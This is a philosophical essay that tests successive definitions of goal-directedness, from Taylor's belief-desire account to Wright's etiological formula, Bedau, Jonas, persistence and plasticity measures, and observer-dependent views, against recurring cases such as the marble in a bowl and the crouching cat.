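Richard Taylor's 1950 definition of goal-directedness appeals to desire and belief. It therefore distinguishes a cat that goes around a fence, which seems to want something on the other side, from a stone, which wants nothing. Later writers wanted to avoid mental terms, but their definitions had so much trouble with missing objects, failures, multiple goals and marbles in bowls that Taylor's is worth testing on the same cases.

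### Belief and desire

Taylor's definition handles nearly all of the counterexamples. Beliefs can be false and desires can go unsatisfied, so the alchemist has a goal although there is no philosopher's stone, and the dog has one although it never leaves the cave. Someone can even want to do something impossible, such as square the circle. Ehring's bird aims to kill if it wants to kill, no matter how often it only wounds. The cat at the mousehole may want cream more than a mouse, but it doesn't expect to get cream by crouching there, so only the mouse is the goal of its crouching. A marble has no goal because it has no beliefs or desires.

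The definition is less helpful about the frog that snaps at a pellet. To decide whether its goal was a fly or any small dark moving thing, we would have to know which of these it desired, and that is no easier to determine.

It is also unclear how much the definition explains. On a common view, to desire something is partly to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The dog's desire to get out then consists partly in a tendency to do things that would get it out if its beliefs were true and nothing interfered. Braithwaite and Nagel were trying to define a tendency much like this, and the condition that nothing interferes raises the problem of obstacles again. We could avoid that problem by taking desire as basic, but then the definition would not be reductive. Tugby similarly regards intention as a teleological notion, so explaining a machine's goal by its designer's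 intention only replaces one such notion with another.

Woodfield extended this kind of account from its central cases to processes whose inner cause is similar enough to wanting, such as the steering of a torpedo. This may well be how people came to speak of torpedoes as having goals, but whether it works as a definition depends on what the similarity is. The torpedo's inner state makes it turn towards the ship, much as a hunter's desire makes him turn towards a deer. But the marble's position on the side of the bowl also makes it move towards the bottom, so causing movement towards an outcome is not enough. A more promising requirement is that the inner state, like a desire, be *about* an outcome. The torpedo would then need something inside it that stands for hitting a ship.

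### Does a thermostat's setting represent anything?

According to Tugby, Adams in 1979 and Faber in 1986 suggested that every goal-directed system contains an internal representation of its goal state, and that this representation determines the goal even if the system never reaches it. Like Taylor's definition, this one copes well with cases where the goal object is missing or the system fails. It also picks out one goal from several if the system represents only one. Tugby's main objection is that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to represent anything.

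An old-fashioned thermostat is a good test of these accounts. It contains a strip made of two metals that bends as it warms. While the strip touches an electrical contact, current flows and the boiler runs. When the room is warm enough, the strip bends away from the contact and the boiler stops. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes how far the strip has to bend before the current stops.

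The view that the contact's position represents 20 degrees has some merit. Each position corresponds to a temperature, and the position stays the same while the room is still cold. Similarly, an alchemist can have an idea of the philosopher's stone even though there is no such stone.

But a representation should also be able to differ from what actually happens. Suppose someone fits the dial badly, so that the room settles at 18 degrees when the dial reads 20. If the contact's position represents whatever temperature the room settles at, it represents 18, and no thermostat can be out of adjustment. If it represents 20, this seems to be only because the manufacturer printed that number on the dial. The thermostat would work the same without the numbers. So the position controls the temperature, but it represents a temperature only for people who can read the dial. If so, the definition again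 depends on the manufacturer's purposes.

No one assigned meanings to the cells in a frog's brain. If some of them respond to small dark moving things, we need another reason to say that they represent flies and misrepresent the pellet. One influential answer is that the cells represent flies because their function is to detect flies, so they fail to perform that function when they respond to a pellet. Nagel could not use this answer to define goals, because he defined functions as contributions to goals. Goals would then depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals. To avoid this circle, we need an account of functions or goals that doesn't rely on either of the other two notions.

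### Behaviour that happens because of what it leads to

The usual way to avoid these counterexamples is to appeal to a thing's history. On what Garson calls the etiological view, a thing's function is the capacity that explains why the thing is there. For example, wipers are on a windscreen because they can remove water from it, so removing water is their function.

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed a related idea, that behaviour is directed at a goal when it occurs because it is required for that goal. On this account, the law governing a hungry rat would be that it makes whichever turn is required for getting food. This law doesn't refer to the rat's brain or its past.

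"Required" is too strong for many cases. If two corridors lead equally quickly to the food, neither is required, but the rat that takes one of them is still seeking the food. The alchemist seeks a stone that nobody could find, so nothing he does is required for finding it. The definition also seems to count the marble as goal-directed, because whenever rolling left is required for reaching the bottom, the marble rolls left. Taylor could exclude the marble by insisting that a truly teleological law is basic, meaning that it doesn't follow from other laws, since the marble's law follows from the law of gravity. But then torpedoes have no goals either, and the rat would turn out to have none if neuroscientists explained its turns by its nerve cells.

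In 1976, Larry Wright gave a weaker condition, which Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes to both men. Behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of outcome *G* if and only if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Perry had asked for the requirement in the second clause in 1917, and Braithwaite's and Nagel's accounts left it out. A rat that presses a lever for food meets the requirement, because pressing tends to produce food and the rat would have stopped pressing long ago if it hadn't. The marble doesn't meet it, because although rolling down the side tends to bring the marble to rest at the bottom, it would have started rolling in the same way if someone had cut a hole there.

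Wright's formula also deals well with the cat. Crouching at mouseholes tends to get mice, even if this hole is empty, and it doesn't tend to get cream. The word "tends" also allows for failure, as with the dog that nobody lets out. But the formula doesn't cover the alchemist, because nothing tends to produce the philosopher's stone. We could say that he does what he *thinks* tends to produce it, but the account then depends on belief again.

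The main dispute is about the word "because". The American philosopher Ruth Millikan asked how *B*'s present tendency to produce *G* could cause anything now. She thought the second clause makes sense only if it means that *B* occurs today because earlier instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. Koons replies that a tendency is a general fact about what leads to what, not a fact about the present occasion, and argues that such facts can enter into causal explanations.

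Koons is right that a general fact is not a future event, so Wright is not committed to backward causation. But the fact that pressing this lever produces food holds for every rat, and a rat that has never seen the lever doesn't press it for that reason. Something must connect the general fact to the particular rat, most obviously the rat's past experience. Natural selection can make the connection for an inherited behaviour, and the engineer's knowledge can make it for a torpedo.

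If we accept Millikan's amendment, a new behaviour cannot have a goal the first time it occurs. Koons raises this objection about functions, and also complains that on her account a function can never be lost, so the sightless eyes of cave fish are still for seeing. The first objection is stronger for goals than for functions. A crow that bends a wire into a hook for the first time, to lift food out of a tube, is surely trying to get the food. One could reply that the crow is doing something old, manipulating objects to get food, but almost any new behaviour is an instance of something old if we describe it broadly enough.

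### The stick and the rock

Wright's formula also has an equilibrium problem. In another paper, Mark Bedau imagined a stick floating down a stream until it comes up against a rock. The stick disturbs the current, creating a backwash that pins it to the rock and tends to keep it there. The stick goes on creating the backwash because it is pinned, and it stays pinned because of the backwash. So the stick creates the backwash because doing so tends to keep it pinned, and by the formula it does so for the sake of staying pinned.

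Koons gives two similar cases. Ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, and the open crack allows the ice to remain. Fast water in a channel prevents silt from settling, and the lack of silt keeps the water fast.

Millikan's amendment does not help here, because the backwash of a moment ago explains the backwash now. Nor is it enough to require selection, so that *B* is present because it tended to produce *G* when alternatives did not. Suppose a hundred sticks float past the rock. Those with the right shape create a backwash and stay, and the others drift away. By evening, the sticks at the rock are there because they create a backwash, yet none of them is trying to stay. Requiring that successful items also be copied, as genes are, would exclude the sticks. But it is hard to see why copying should be necessary for having a goal, and a learned behaviour is not obviously copied in the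 way a gene is.

On Millikan's reading, the formula is reductive, unlike the accounts based on desire, since "tends" and "because" are ordinary causal words and *G* stands for any outcome. But the formula then counts the stick as goal-directed. If someone replies that "because" has a special sense for purposes that doesn't apply to the stick, the formula is no longer reductive.

### Outcomes that are good for something

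Nothing bad happens to the stick if it floats away. Koons reports that Woodfield considered Wright's condition necessary but not sufficient, and wanted to also require that the effect contribute to the organism's well-being. Bedau excluded the marble for a similar reason, because its behaviour isn't good for anyone or anything.

In his sense, *X* is good for *Y* only if *Y* has interests that don't depend on anyone else's valuing *Y*, and *X* promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably has no attitude towards it. A steady supply of water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because nothing can make a whirlpool better or worse off.

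To test his diagnosis, Bedau adds a benefit to the marble and bowl without changing how the marble moves. He imagines a creature with an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl, and people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The creature benefits from its balance and the people from their measurement. In both cases, Bedau says, the marble's behaviour has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. He denies that the greater complexity of the whole explains the change, because a solar system can be very complex and contain a simple equilibrium system without any of it having a goal.

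The instrument example is not decisive, because the people who use it already have the goal of measuring stability, and perhaps that goal makes the difference rather than the benefit to them. We can separate the two with a case in which nobody has any plans. Rain collects in a hollow in a rock, whichever side it lands on, and flows back if the wind pushes it up the edge. Birds drink there and would die without it. The water's behaviour is plastic, persistent and good for the birds, yet the water is not trying to reach the bottom of the hollow. Bedau can accept this, because he claims only that value is necessary, but we still lack a full definition.

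Treating value as a necessary condition does help with some of the earlier cases. Ehring's bird benefits from killing its prey but not from merely wounding it, so we have a reason to say that it aims to kill and keeps failing. The frog benefits from food, not from small dark things as such. The rat doesn't benefit from getting sawdust on its paws. But mice and cream are both good for the cat, so we can't use value to determine which of them it is waiting for.

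Some goals are also bad for everyone concerned. The radar-controlled gun that destroyed its own commander's car did no good to the people it was meant to serve, yet Rosenblueth and Wiener thought it had a purpose. Bedau allows for some such cases by adding that it is enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. This covers the alchemist but not the gun's pursuit of the car, which nobody intended. The addition also brings belief and intention back into the account.

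Whether the value account is reductive depends on what makes something good for a plant. If something is good for a plant because it helps the plant achieve its natural ends, the account is circular. Bedau replies that other theories of value are available, and that two notions can be informative together even if they depend on each other. That is true of many notions in philosophy and science, but it would not give us a reductive definition. Bedau admits that his proposal may mean giving up on a purely descriptive account.

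Koons tries to break the circle by defining the good through Wright's formula. In his account, which concerns functions, a feature has a function if three things are true:

1. Things of that kind have the feature partly because of what it causes.
2. The feature belongs to a system of such features, most of which make it more likely that the others will succeed.
3. This harmony helps to explain why things of that kind exist.

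The good of the organism then consists in performing its main functions successfully. A heart, lungs and kidneys help one another function, whereas the stick has only one feature that meets Wright's formula, so there is no other such feature for it to be in harmony with.

None of this mentions goals or interests, so it looks reductive, but it relies on a difference of degree. In a river, fast water keeps the channel clear, a clear channel keeps the water deep, and deep water slows the growth of weeds that would hold back the flow. Each of these helps the others, and together they help explain why the river is still there. Koons would presumably say this is too little harmony, but he gives no measure of how much is enough.

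### A machine with nothing at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas had attacked the feedback account more directly in a 1953 essay. He objected that a feedback machine has no needs of its own, so nothing it does can matter to it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconstructs the argument from this essay and Jonas's later work.

Jonas considers a pilot steering a ship. The pilot uses instruments and motors, but we readily say that the purpose is his and not the ship's. If automatic steering replaces him, the cyberneticians have to attribute the purpose to the whole arrangement of sensors, motors and ship. Jonas thinks the automatic steering has taken over only the means. The pilot corrected the ship's course because he was going somewhere, and his corrections alone do not explain why he was going there. If he was only following orders, we have to ask about the purposes of whoever gave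 them, and so on until we reach what Jonas calls "the ends by which we live".

Jonas finds those ends in metabolism. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an animal has to keep taking in matter and energy or it will fall apart. He concludes that continuing to exist is the organism's own goal. A torpedo loses nothing when it misses its ship. The patient with purpose tremor may move like a badly damped machine, but Jonas thinks only the patient has failed at something, because he was thirsty.

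This explains well why we care about the patient's failure and not the machine's, but it is a weaker argument that the machine has no goal. A torpedo could be trying to hit a ship without being any worse off if it misses, just as a person can try to finish a crossword she doesn't much care about. Jonas also has to show why needing food to survive makes survival an organism's goal. A candle flame needs wax to keep burning, and it draws that wax up itself, but this doesn't make burning its goal.

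Even if survival is every organism's goal, we still need to explain its other goals. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, so their own survival doesn't explain the journey. The cat's need for food could be met by either the mouse or the cream, so that need doesn't tell us which one the cat is after.

Jonas believed that we recognise purpose in other organisms only because we experience it in ourselves, or as he put it, "life can be known only by life". He did not intend to define purpose in purely physical terms. If he was right, the project that began in 1943 could not have succeeded. But people ascribe goals to amoebas and torpedoes, whose inner lives they can't imagine, and they usually agree about what those goals are, so their own experience can't be the only evidence they use.

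### Living organisation

More recent writers have tried to describe the self-maintenance that interested Jonas without relying on inner experience. Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour. In their view, an animal's habits depend on one another much as its organs do. Reaching for a fridge handle, for example, depends on the legs holding the body up. The habits form a network that keeps itself going, and the animal's goals ultimately serve to maintain it.

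They require three things of teleological behaviour. It must begin in a way that depends on the goal. While it is going on, the animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. And it must end in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal, whether the animal succeeds or fails. The first requirement excludes lucky results. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there in order to find it, although they do bend down in order to get it.

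The most original requirement concerns what the animal does after it succeeds or fails. After success, it should move on to something else, as a thirsty person who has found a glass stops looking for one and looks for a drink. After failure, it should adjust its method, try another, or give up and turn to a different goal. An animal that repeats the same movement forever, whatever happens, is not pursuing a goal.

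Barandiaran and Rama compare a goal to a valley towards which a ball rolls, but the landscape has to change when the ball gets there. This excludes the marble, because a bowl stays the same shape after the marble reaches the bottom. They also point out that if every state in which a system settles were a goal, an animal could never make a mistake, and its main goal would be to die.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate mistakes with an experiment that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An infant between 8 and 12 months old watches an adult hide a toy in place A and finds it there, at least three times in a row. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches toward A. Barandiaran and Rama attribute this to a failure of coordination between the habit of reaching toward A and the memory of seeing the toy go into B. Other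 results fit this explanation. Infants don't reliably make the mistake if they only have to look at the right place, and they do significantly better on the B trials if they search standing up instead of sitting down.

But poor coordination doesn't by itself show which of the two tendencies was the mistake. If the infant's goal was to touch A again, its reach was correct. We call the reach a mistake because we think the infant wanted the toy. Infants' behavior afterwards is evidence for this. They look at the adults more after a failed search, and psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that some then go straight to B. The requirement about endings is therefore more useful for finding the goal than the idea of failed coordination.

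The account also covers some missing goals. A migrating bird may fly to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, because its navigation still leads it there. This explanation works for places that used to be suitable, but it is less clear what in an alchemist's habits, other than his thoughts about the philosopher's stone, could lead him towards something that never existed.

Machines can come close to meeting the three requirements. Before spinning, a modern washing machine checks whether the clothes are evenly spread. If they aren't, it turns the drum back and forth to rearrange them and tries again. After several failures it stops, drains the water and shows an error code. It starts in response to the right conditions, compensates, adjusts its method and abandons the attempt. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that designers and users assign the machine its goals from outside, and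 that it has no self-maintaining network of its own for its failures to affect. They call artefacts goal-directed in this derived sense but not truly teleological. The three requirements then matter less than the self-maintenance behind them, which returns us to Jonas's claim that only something with a stake in its own survival can have a goal of its own.

Their definition also isn't reductive, since its first requirement is that the animal begins the behaviour "as goal-directed". They don't regard this as a defect. They criticise the cyberneticians for tending to be reductive, and they hold that goals are real things in the world. They hope to describe goals mathematically, as temporary states towards which behaviour tends, but leave the precise description for later. If someone could supply that description without first deciding which of those states are goals, the account might become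 reductive.

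## Do the failures show that "goal" has no definitional core?

After so many counterexamples, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can define "goal-directed" because the word has no definitional core. This could mean any of three things:

1. No reductive definition exists.
2. No definition of any kind exists, even one that uses words such as "goal" or "intention".
3. The word has central cases, such as a cat chasing a mouse, but no feature is common to everything it applies to.

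If no definition of any kind exists, then no reductive one does either, but otherwise the claims are independent. A word can have a definition even if the things it applies to share no common feature. In baseball, a strike may be a swing that misses or a good pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. These have little in common, but the rule book defines "strike" exactly by listing the possibilities. A word can also lack a definition even if the things it applies to share a feature. The philosopher G. E. Moore, for example, held that all yellow things share a simple quality that nobody can define.

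### What repeated failure is evidence for

Nearly all the definitions that the counterexamples refuted were meant to be reductive, so the counterexamples are mainly evidence about whether a reductive definition exists. They give little support to the claim that no definition of any kind exists. Richard Taylor's definition in terms of belief and desire handles the philosopher's stone, the trapped dog and the cat's cream. It does not cover torpedoes, but it may well be right about the goals that people have.

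The counterexamples also don't show that goal-directed things have nothing in common. The marble in a bowl shows that plasticity and persistence are not sufficient for having a goal, but everything that has a goal might be plastic and persistent. Only counterexamples to necessary conditions, such as the philosopher's stone, rule out a proposed common feature, and each rules out just one.

The number of failures is weak evidence even against reductive definitions. A fairly small group of writers worked on the problem for about 35 years, and most of them started from the same idea, that a goal-directed system adjusts to disturbances. Their failures tell us little about definitions that start from a different idea. A satisfactory definition can also take longer than 35 years to find, since mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had one for a limit.

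An argument that covers every definition of a certain type would be stronger evidence. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation but have different goals, then no definition based only on actual or possible behaviour could be correct. The freezers set to −300 °C and −400 °C may be such a pair, though one could deny that their goals differ. The argument also doesn't affect definitions that refer to a system's history or inner workings, which could distinguish the freezers by the positions of their dials.

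### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Many games have winners, but patience is played alone, and a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. He found only overlapping similarities, like those of build, features and eye colour among members of a family. He compared such a concept to a thread, which can be strong even though no fibre runs through its whole length.

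"Game" may not have been the best example for Wittgenstein to use of a word whose uses share no common feature. In 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they choose to hit it there with a club. Philosophers still argue about whether this definition covers every game, but it works much better than Wittgenstein's discussion would lead readers to expect. So failing to see a common feature is weak evidence that there isn't one.

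Morton Beckner made the idea more precise in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959). He called a class "polytypic" with respect to a set of properties if each member has many of the properties and each property belongs to many members but not to all. This is useful for classifying organisms, since a group of plants may be easy to recognise even if no single character is common to all its members.

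We can try the same approach with goals. The table uses four properties from earlier definitions. "Matched response" means the response is directively correlated, in Sommerhoff's sense, with the circumstances.

| Case | Compensates for disturbances | Matched response | Outcome benefits something | Wants the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frog's quick strike at a fly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
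| Gun tracking its commander's car | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person with a lottery ticket | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rainwater in a hollow where birds drink | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some entries are open to dispute, such as whether the frog wants the fly, but if we accept them, the first four cases fit Wittgenstein's description well, because each shares a property with the cat and no property belongs to all four. If we require any two properties, we correctly include those four and exclude the marble, but we also include the rainwater. If we require three, we exclude the rainwater but also the frog, the gun and the lottery player.

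We could give some properties more weight or add a fifth, but then we would again be proposing definitions and testing them against cases. A rule such as "at least two of these four" is itself a reductive definition if none of the four properties involves goals or wants. Beckner avoided such rules by leaving "many" unspecified. This protects a polytypic concept from counterexamples, but we then can't use the concept to settle disputes about thermostats.

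### One core with extensions, or several concepts?

Woodfield holds that wanting is the core of the concept of a goal, and that we extend the concept to processes that resemble wanting. His view explains why people are more certain that hunters have goals than that thermostats do. They agree about the central case but not about how closely a process must resemble wanting to count. On this view, the core has a definition, though not a reductive one, and the extensions may have no exact boundary.

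A word can also be extended to things that are related to its original cases without resembling them. Aristotle pointed out that we call a person healthy, but also a diet that produces health and a complexion that is a sign of it. A torpedo might similarly count as goal-directed because it serves someone's goals, even if nothing inside it is much like a desire. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because nobody wanted the radar-controlled gun to follow its commander's car, and nobody designed the tadpole.

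Perhaps "goal-directed" instead expresses several distinct concepts. Okasha separates the mid-century debate about the apparent goal-directedness of living things from a later debate about whether non-human animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior". Psychologists often use that phrase narrowly. In an experiment Christopher Adams reported in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, which he then made unattractive by pairing them with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had earned only 100 pellets pressed less than before, whereas those that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call the first group's pressing goal-directed and the second group's a habit.

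Braithwaite would probably have counted both groups as goal-directed during training, since a well-practised rat can reach the lever from anywhere in its cage. If he and the psychologists were defining different things, neither definition counts against the other. The alchemist has a goal in the sense that involves intentions, so he may likewise be no objection to a definition of the kind of goal a thermostat has.

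Splitting "goal" into separate concepts doesn't resolve every counterexample, because some arise within a single concept. The cat waiting for a mouse and the cat waiting for cream both have goals in the sense that applies to animals. If the thermostat and the marble differ, they differ in the sense that applies to regulation.

Some linguistic evidence also counts against a simple ambiguity. If a word has two unrelated meanings, using it once for both usually sounds like a joke, as in "The bank was muddy and charged high interest". But "The captain and the torpedo were both trying to hit the ship" sounds only slightly odd, so the meanings of "trying" here seem at least closely related.

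### An irreducible power

Tugby treats goal-directedness as an irreducible power, a disposition that determines what a system would do but cannot be defined in terms of what it would do. Unlike a glass's fragility, a falcon's power to catch prey is plastic and persistent.

This account deals easily with the trapped dog, because a power is directed at a particular result whether or not the result occurs. Philosophers explain this directedness in different ways. Some call it "physical intentionality", comparing it to thought, which can be about things that don't exist. Alexander Bird treats it as a relation between properties, so that being fragile is related to breaking even in a world where nothing breaks. Nick Kroll holds that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end.

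A power can be irreducible and still depend on physics. Tugby says that simpler powers of a system's parts may ground its goal-directedness, and that grounding is not the same as reduction. For example, a falcon may have its goal entirely because of how its nerves and muscles are arranged, even if no definition in terms of nerves and muscles covers falcons, amoebas and torpedoes together. So one can accept that there is no reductive definition without believing in entelechies.

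The account's main difficulty is that it explains less than it seems to. On this account, the crouching cat is after a mouse and not cream because its crouching comes from a power directed at mice. But the cat also has the power to get cream, so we still have to explain why one power is at work and not the other. The account also needs a way to exclude the marble. Tugby recognises that a low threshold for plasticity and persistence would make most or even all powers goal-directed. He also says it is unclear whether powers can account for impossible goals, since it is odd to say that someone has the power to square the circle.

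The failure of the reductive definitions supports irreducible powers only modestly. It removes some competitors, but definitions based on history or value are still available, and the powers account has trouble with several of the same cases.

### Replacing the ordinary concept

A scientist might reply that a definition of "goal" doesn't have to fit every ordinary use of the word. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one "explication". The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems) and as simple as those requirements allow. His example was "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could say much more about animals that share gills and cold blood than about everything that swims in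 the sea. Nobody treats the older use of the word as a counterexample to the zoologists' definition.

An explication replaces an ordinary concept with a more precise one, so it may still be acceptable if it fails to cover some ordinary cases. Engineers who define goal-directedness by negative feedback, for example, can leave the alchemist's search for the philosopher's stone for psychologists to explain. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have had something like this in mind when they insisted that purpose should be a scientific concept. Nagel can't use this reply so easily, because he claimed that we can restate teleological statements without losing any of their content, which is a claim about what people already mean.

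Some counterexamples are still a problem even if a definition doesn't have to match ordinary usage. A definition that gives the crouching cat the goal of getting cream would lead a biologist to expect the cat to follow the cream bowl, which it doesn't. A concept that covers every stable system may be exact, but it isn't fruitful if the word "stable" already describes the same systems.

An explication can also go against expert opinion. McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree, although biologists conventionally deny that evolution has goals. He relies on "field theory", which holds that something larger surrounds a goal-directed entity and guides it, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium. One could treat his conclusion as a counterexample to the theory or as a discovery about evolution. On Carnap's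 approach, the choice depends not only on how strange it sounds to group evolutionary trends with bacteria following gradients, but also on whether the grouping helps biologists explain anything.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject, since a useful new concept with the same name may not tell us what makes it true that the cat is after the mouse. The objection is fair when the question is about the ordinary concept, but it doesn't show that the ordinary concept is the one biologists need.

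### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Lee and McShea put the search for necessary and sufficient conditions on hold and instead measured systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They defined persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the subject closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. A subject moving at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the extra length of path that goes with each extra unit of starting distance. If starting 10 centimetres further away adds 20 centimetres to the path, *S* is 2 and *Q* is 0.5.

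They applied these formulas to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria alternate between straight runs and random turns, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves were towards the higher concentration. That is about 52.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so *P* is about 0.045. The figure was similar along most of the channel.

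The other subject was a person who searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger across it. The finger could move only along the lines of a grid, with points about 2.5 centimetres apart. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the heat at an average distance of about 3.9 units. Between 3 and 4 units away, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) were towards the source, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance, so *P* was about 0.48.

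| Subject | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.03 to 0.05 in most of the channel | 0.714 or 0.502, depending on the finishing line |
| Person seeking heat | 0.39 to 0.48 between 1 and 4 units away, 0.09 to 0.26 between 4 and 12 | 0.176 |

Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two subjects because the experiments were so different. The person's plasticity is also hard to interpret, because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line, but the finger had to follow the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 up would be 5 units away, but the shortest possible path to it would be 7, so even a searcher who took that path would score less than 1.

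Their evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent is that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. This evidence is weak if the comparison between the subjects isn't meaningful, but a hypothetical case shows the independence more clearly. Suppose one walker takes 1-metre steps, each at an angle that brings her only 10 centimetres closer to her goal. All her moves are good, so *P* is 1, but her path is ten times longer than necessary, so *Q* is 0.1. A second walker, 10 metres from his goal, makes 90 random 1-centimetre shuffles and then takes ten 1-metre strides straight there. About 55 of his 100 moves are good, so *P* is about 0.1, but his path is 10.9 metres long. If his path is longer by the same proportion whatever distance he starts from, *Q* is about 0.92.

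So goal-directedness may come in degrees and have more than one dimension, and McShea and Babcock similarly argue that certain dichotomies have distorted debates about teleology. But the concept could still have a core. Temperature comes in degrees, and the size of a rectangular field has two dimensions, but both have exact definitions.

We can't use the measurements to determine which systems have goals, and Lee and McShea don't claim that we can. A marble rolling slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the bacteria and the person. The person also scored above 0 at distances where the heat was usually too faint to feel. Lee and McShea think this was partly because the person turned back from the edges of the plate to explore new areas. So a positive score doesn't show that anything from the goal is guiding the subject.

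An investigator has to choose the goal before calculating either score. Lee and McShea chose the bacteria's finishing lines arbitrarily, and moving the line changed the plasticity score from 0.714 to 0.502. They also counted only the bacteria that reached the line. A dog that never gets out of its cave has no finished path to measure, so it has no plasticity score, although we can still count its moves towards the door.

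### Does the goal depend on the observer?

If an investigator has to choose the goal, perhaps there is no fact about what the goal is apart from that choice. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise attempts to detect goals in artificial intelligence, but most of their examples concern a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

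One proposal they criticise (MacDermott et al., 2024) measures how well we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it is trying its best to achieve a given goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching carefully from one wandering at random. This is the problem of the missing goal object again, but a flaw in one measure gives us no reason to think that the mouse's goal depends on who is watching.

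Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about descriptions is more general. The cat might be after a mouse or any rodent, and the mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would stop its hunger. For any description of a goal, we can add another condition and ask whether it was part of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can generally answer such questions without first defining the goals very precisely, which is impractical outside simple examples.

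This shows that we may sometimes have to choose between descriptions, but not that every choice is equally good. People can reasonably disagree about where a mountain begins, but Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only this piece. But if it ignores water and follows the cheese whenever someone moves it, we have good reason to deny that it is looking for water.

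Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numerical settings, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that very different settings can produce the same behaviour. They acknowledge that the result may reflect the limits of the programs they used. It is also doubtful that a network that only sorts points into two groups has a goal.

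Rajcic and Søgaard draw on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer usually can't work out what its circuits will do, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if predictions made this way are reliable and detailed.

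Dennett saw that one could take the same stance towards a lectern and say that it wants to stay where it is, but he replied that this gives us no predictions we didn't already have. The same reply excludes the marble, since anyone who knows where the bowl is lowest can predict where the marble will stop. However, this seems to make whether a system has a goal depend on what the observer knows. People who thought that stones seek their natural place found this useful for predicting where stones would go, and a being who could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention goals.

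Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker placing an order for shares. He denied that such beings would show that there are no goals. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that the broker could have placed the same order by many other movements, for example by using a different telephone. This pattern is much like Braithwaite's plasticity. It exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, so Dennett's account makes goals less dependent on observers than it first appears to.

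Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Dennett in saying that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the observer's model. They also recommend simulations to find out how goal-directed behaviour emerges, and propose treating it as a phenomenon that comes before its role in explanation. These ideas are hard to combine, because if goal-directed behaviour can emerge in a simulation before anyone uses it to explain anything, then at least part of what the observer measures was already there.
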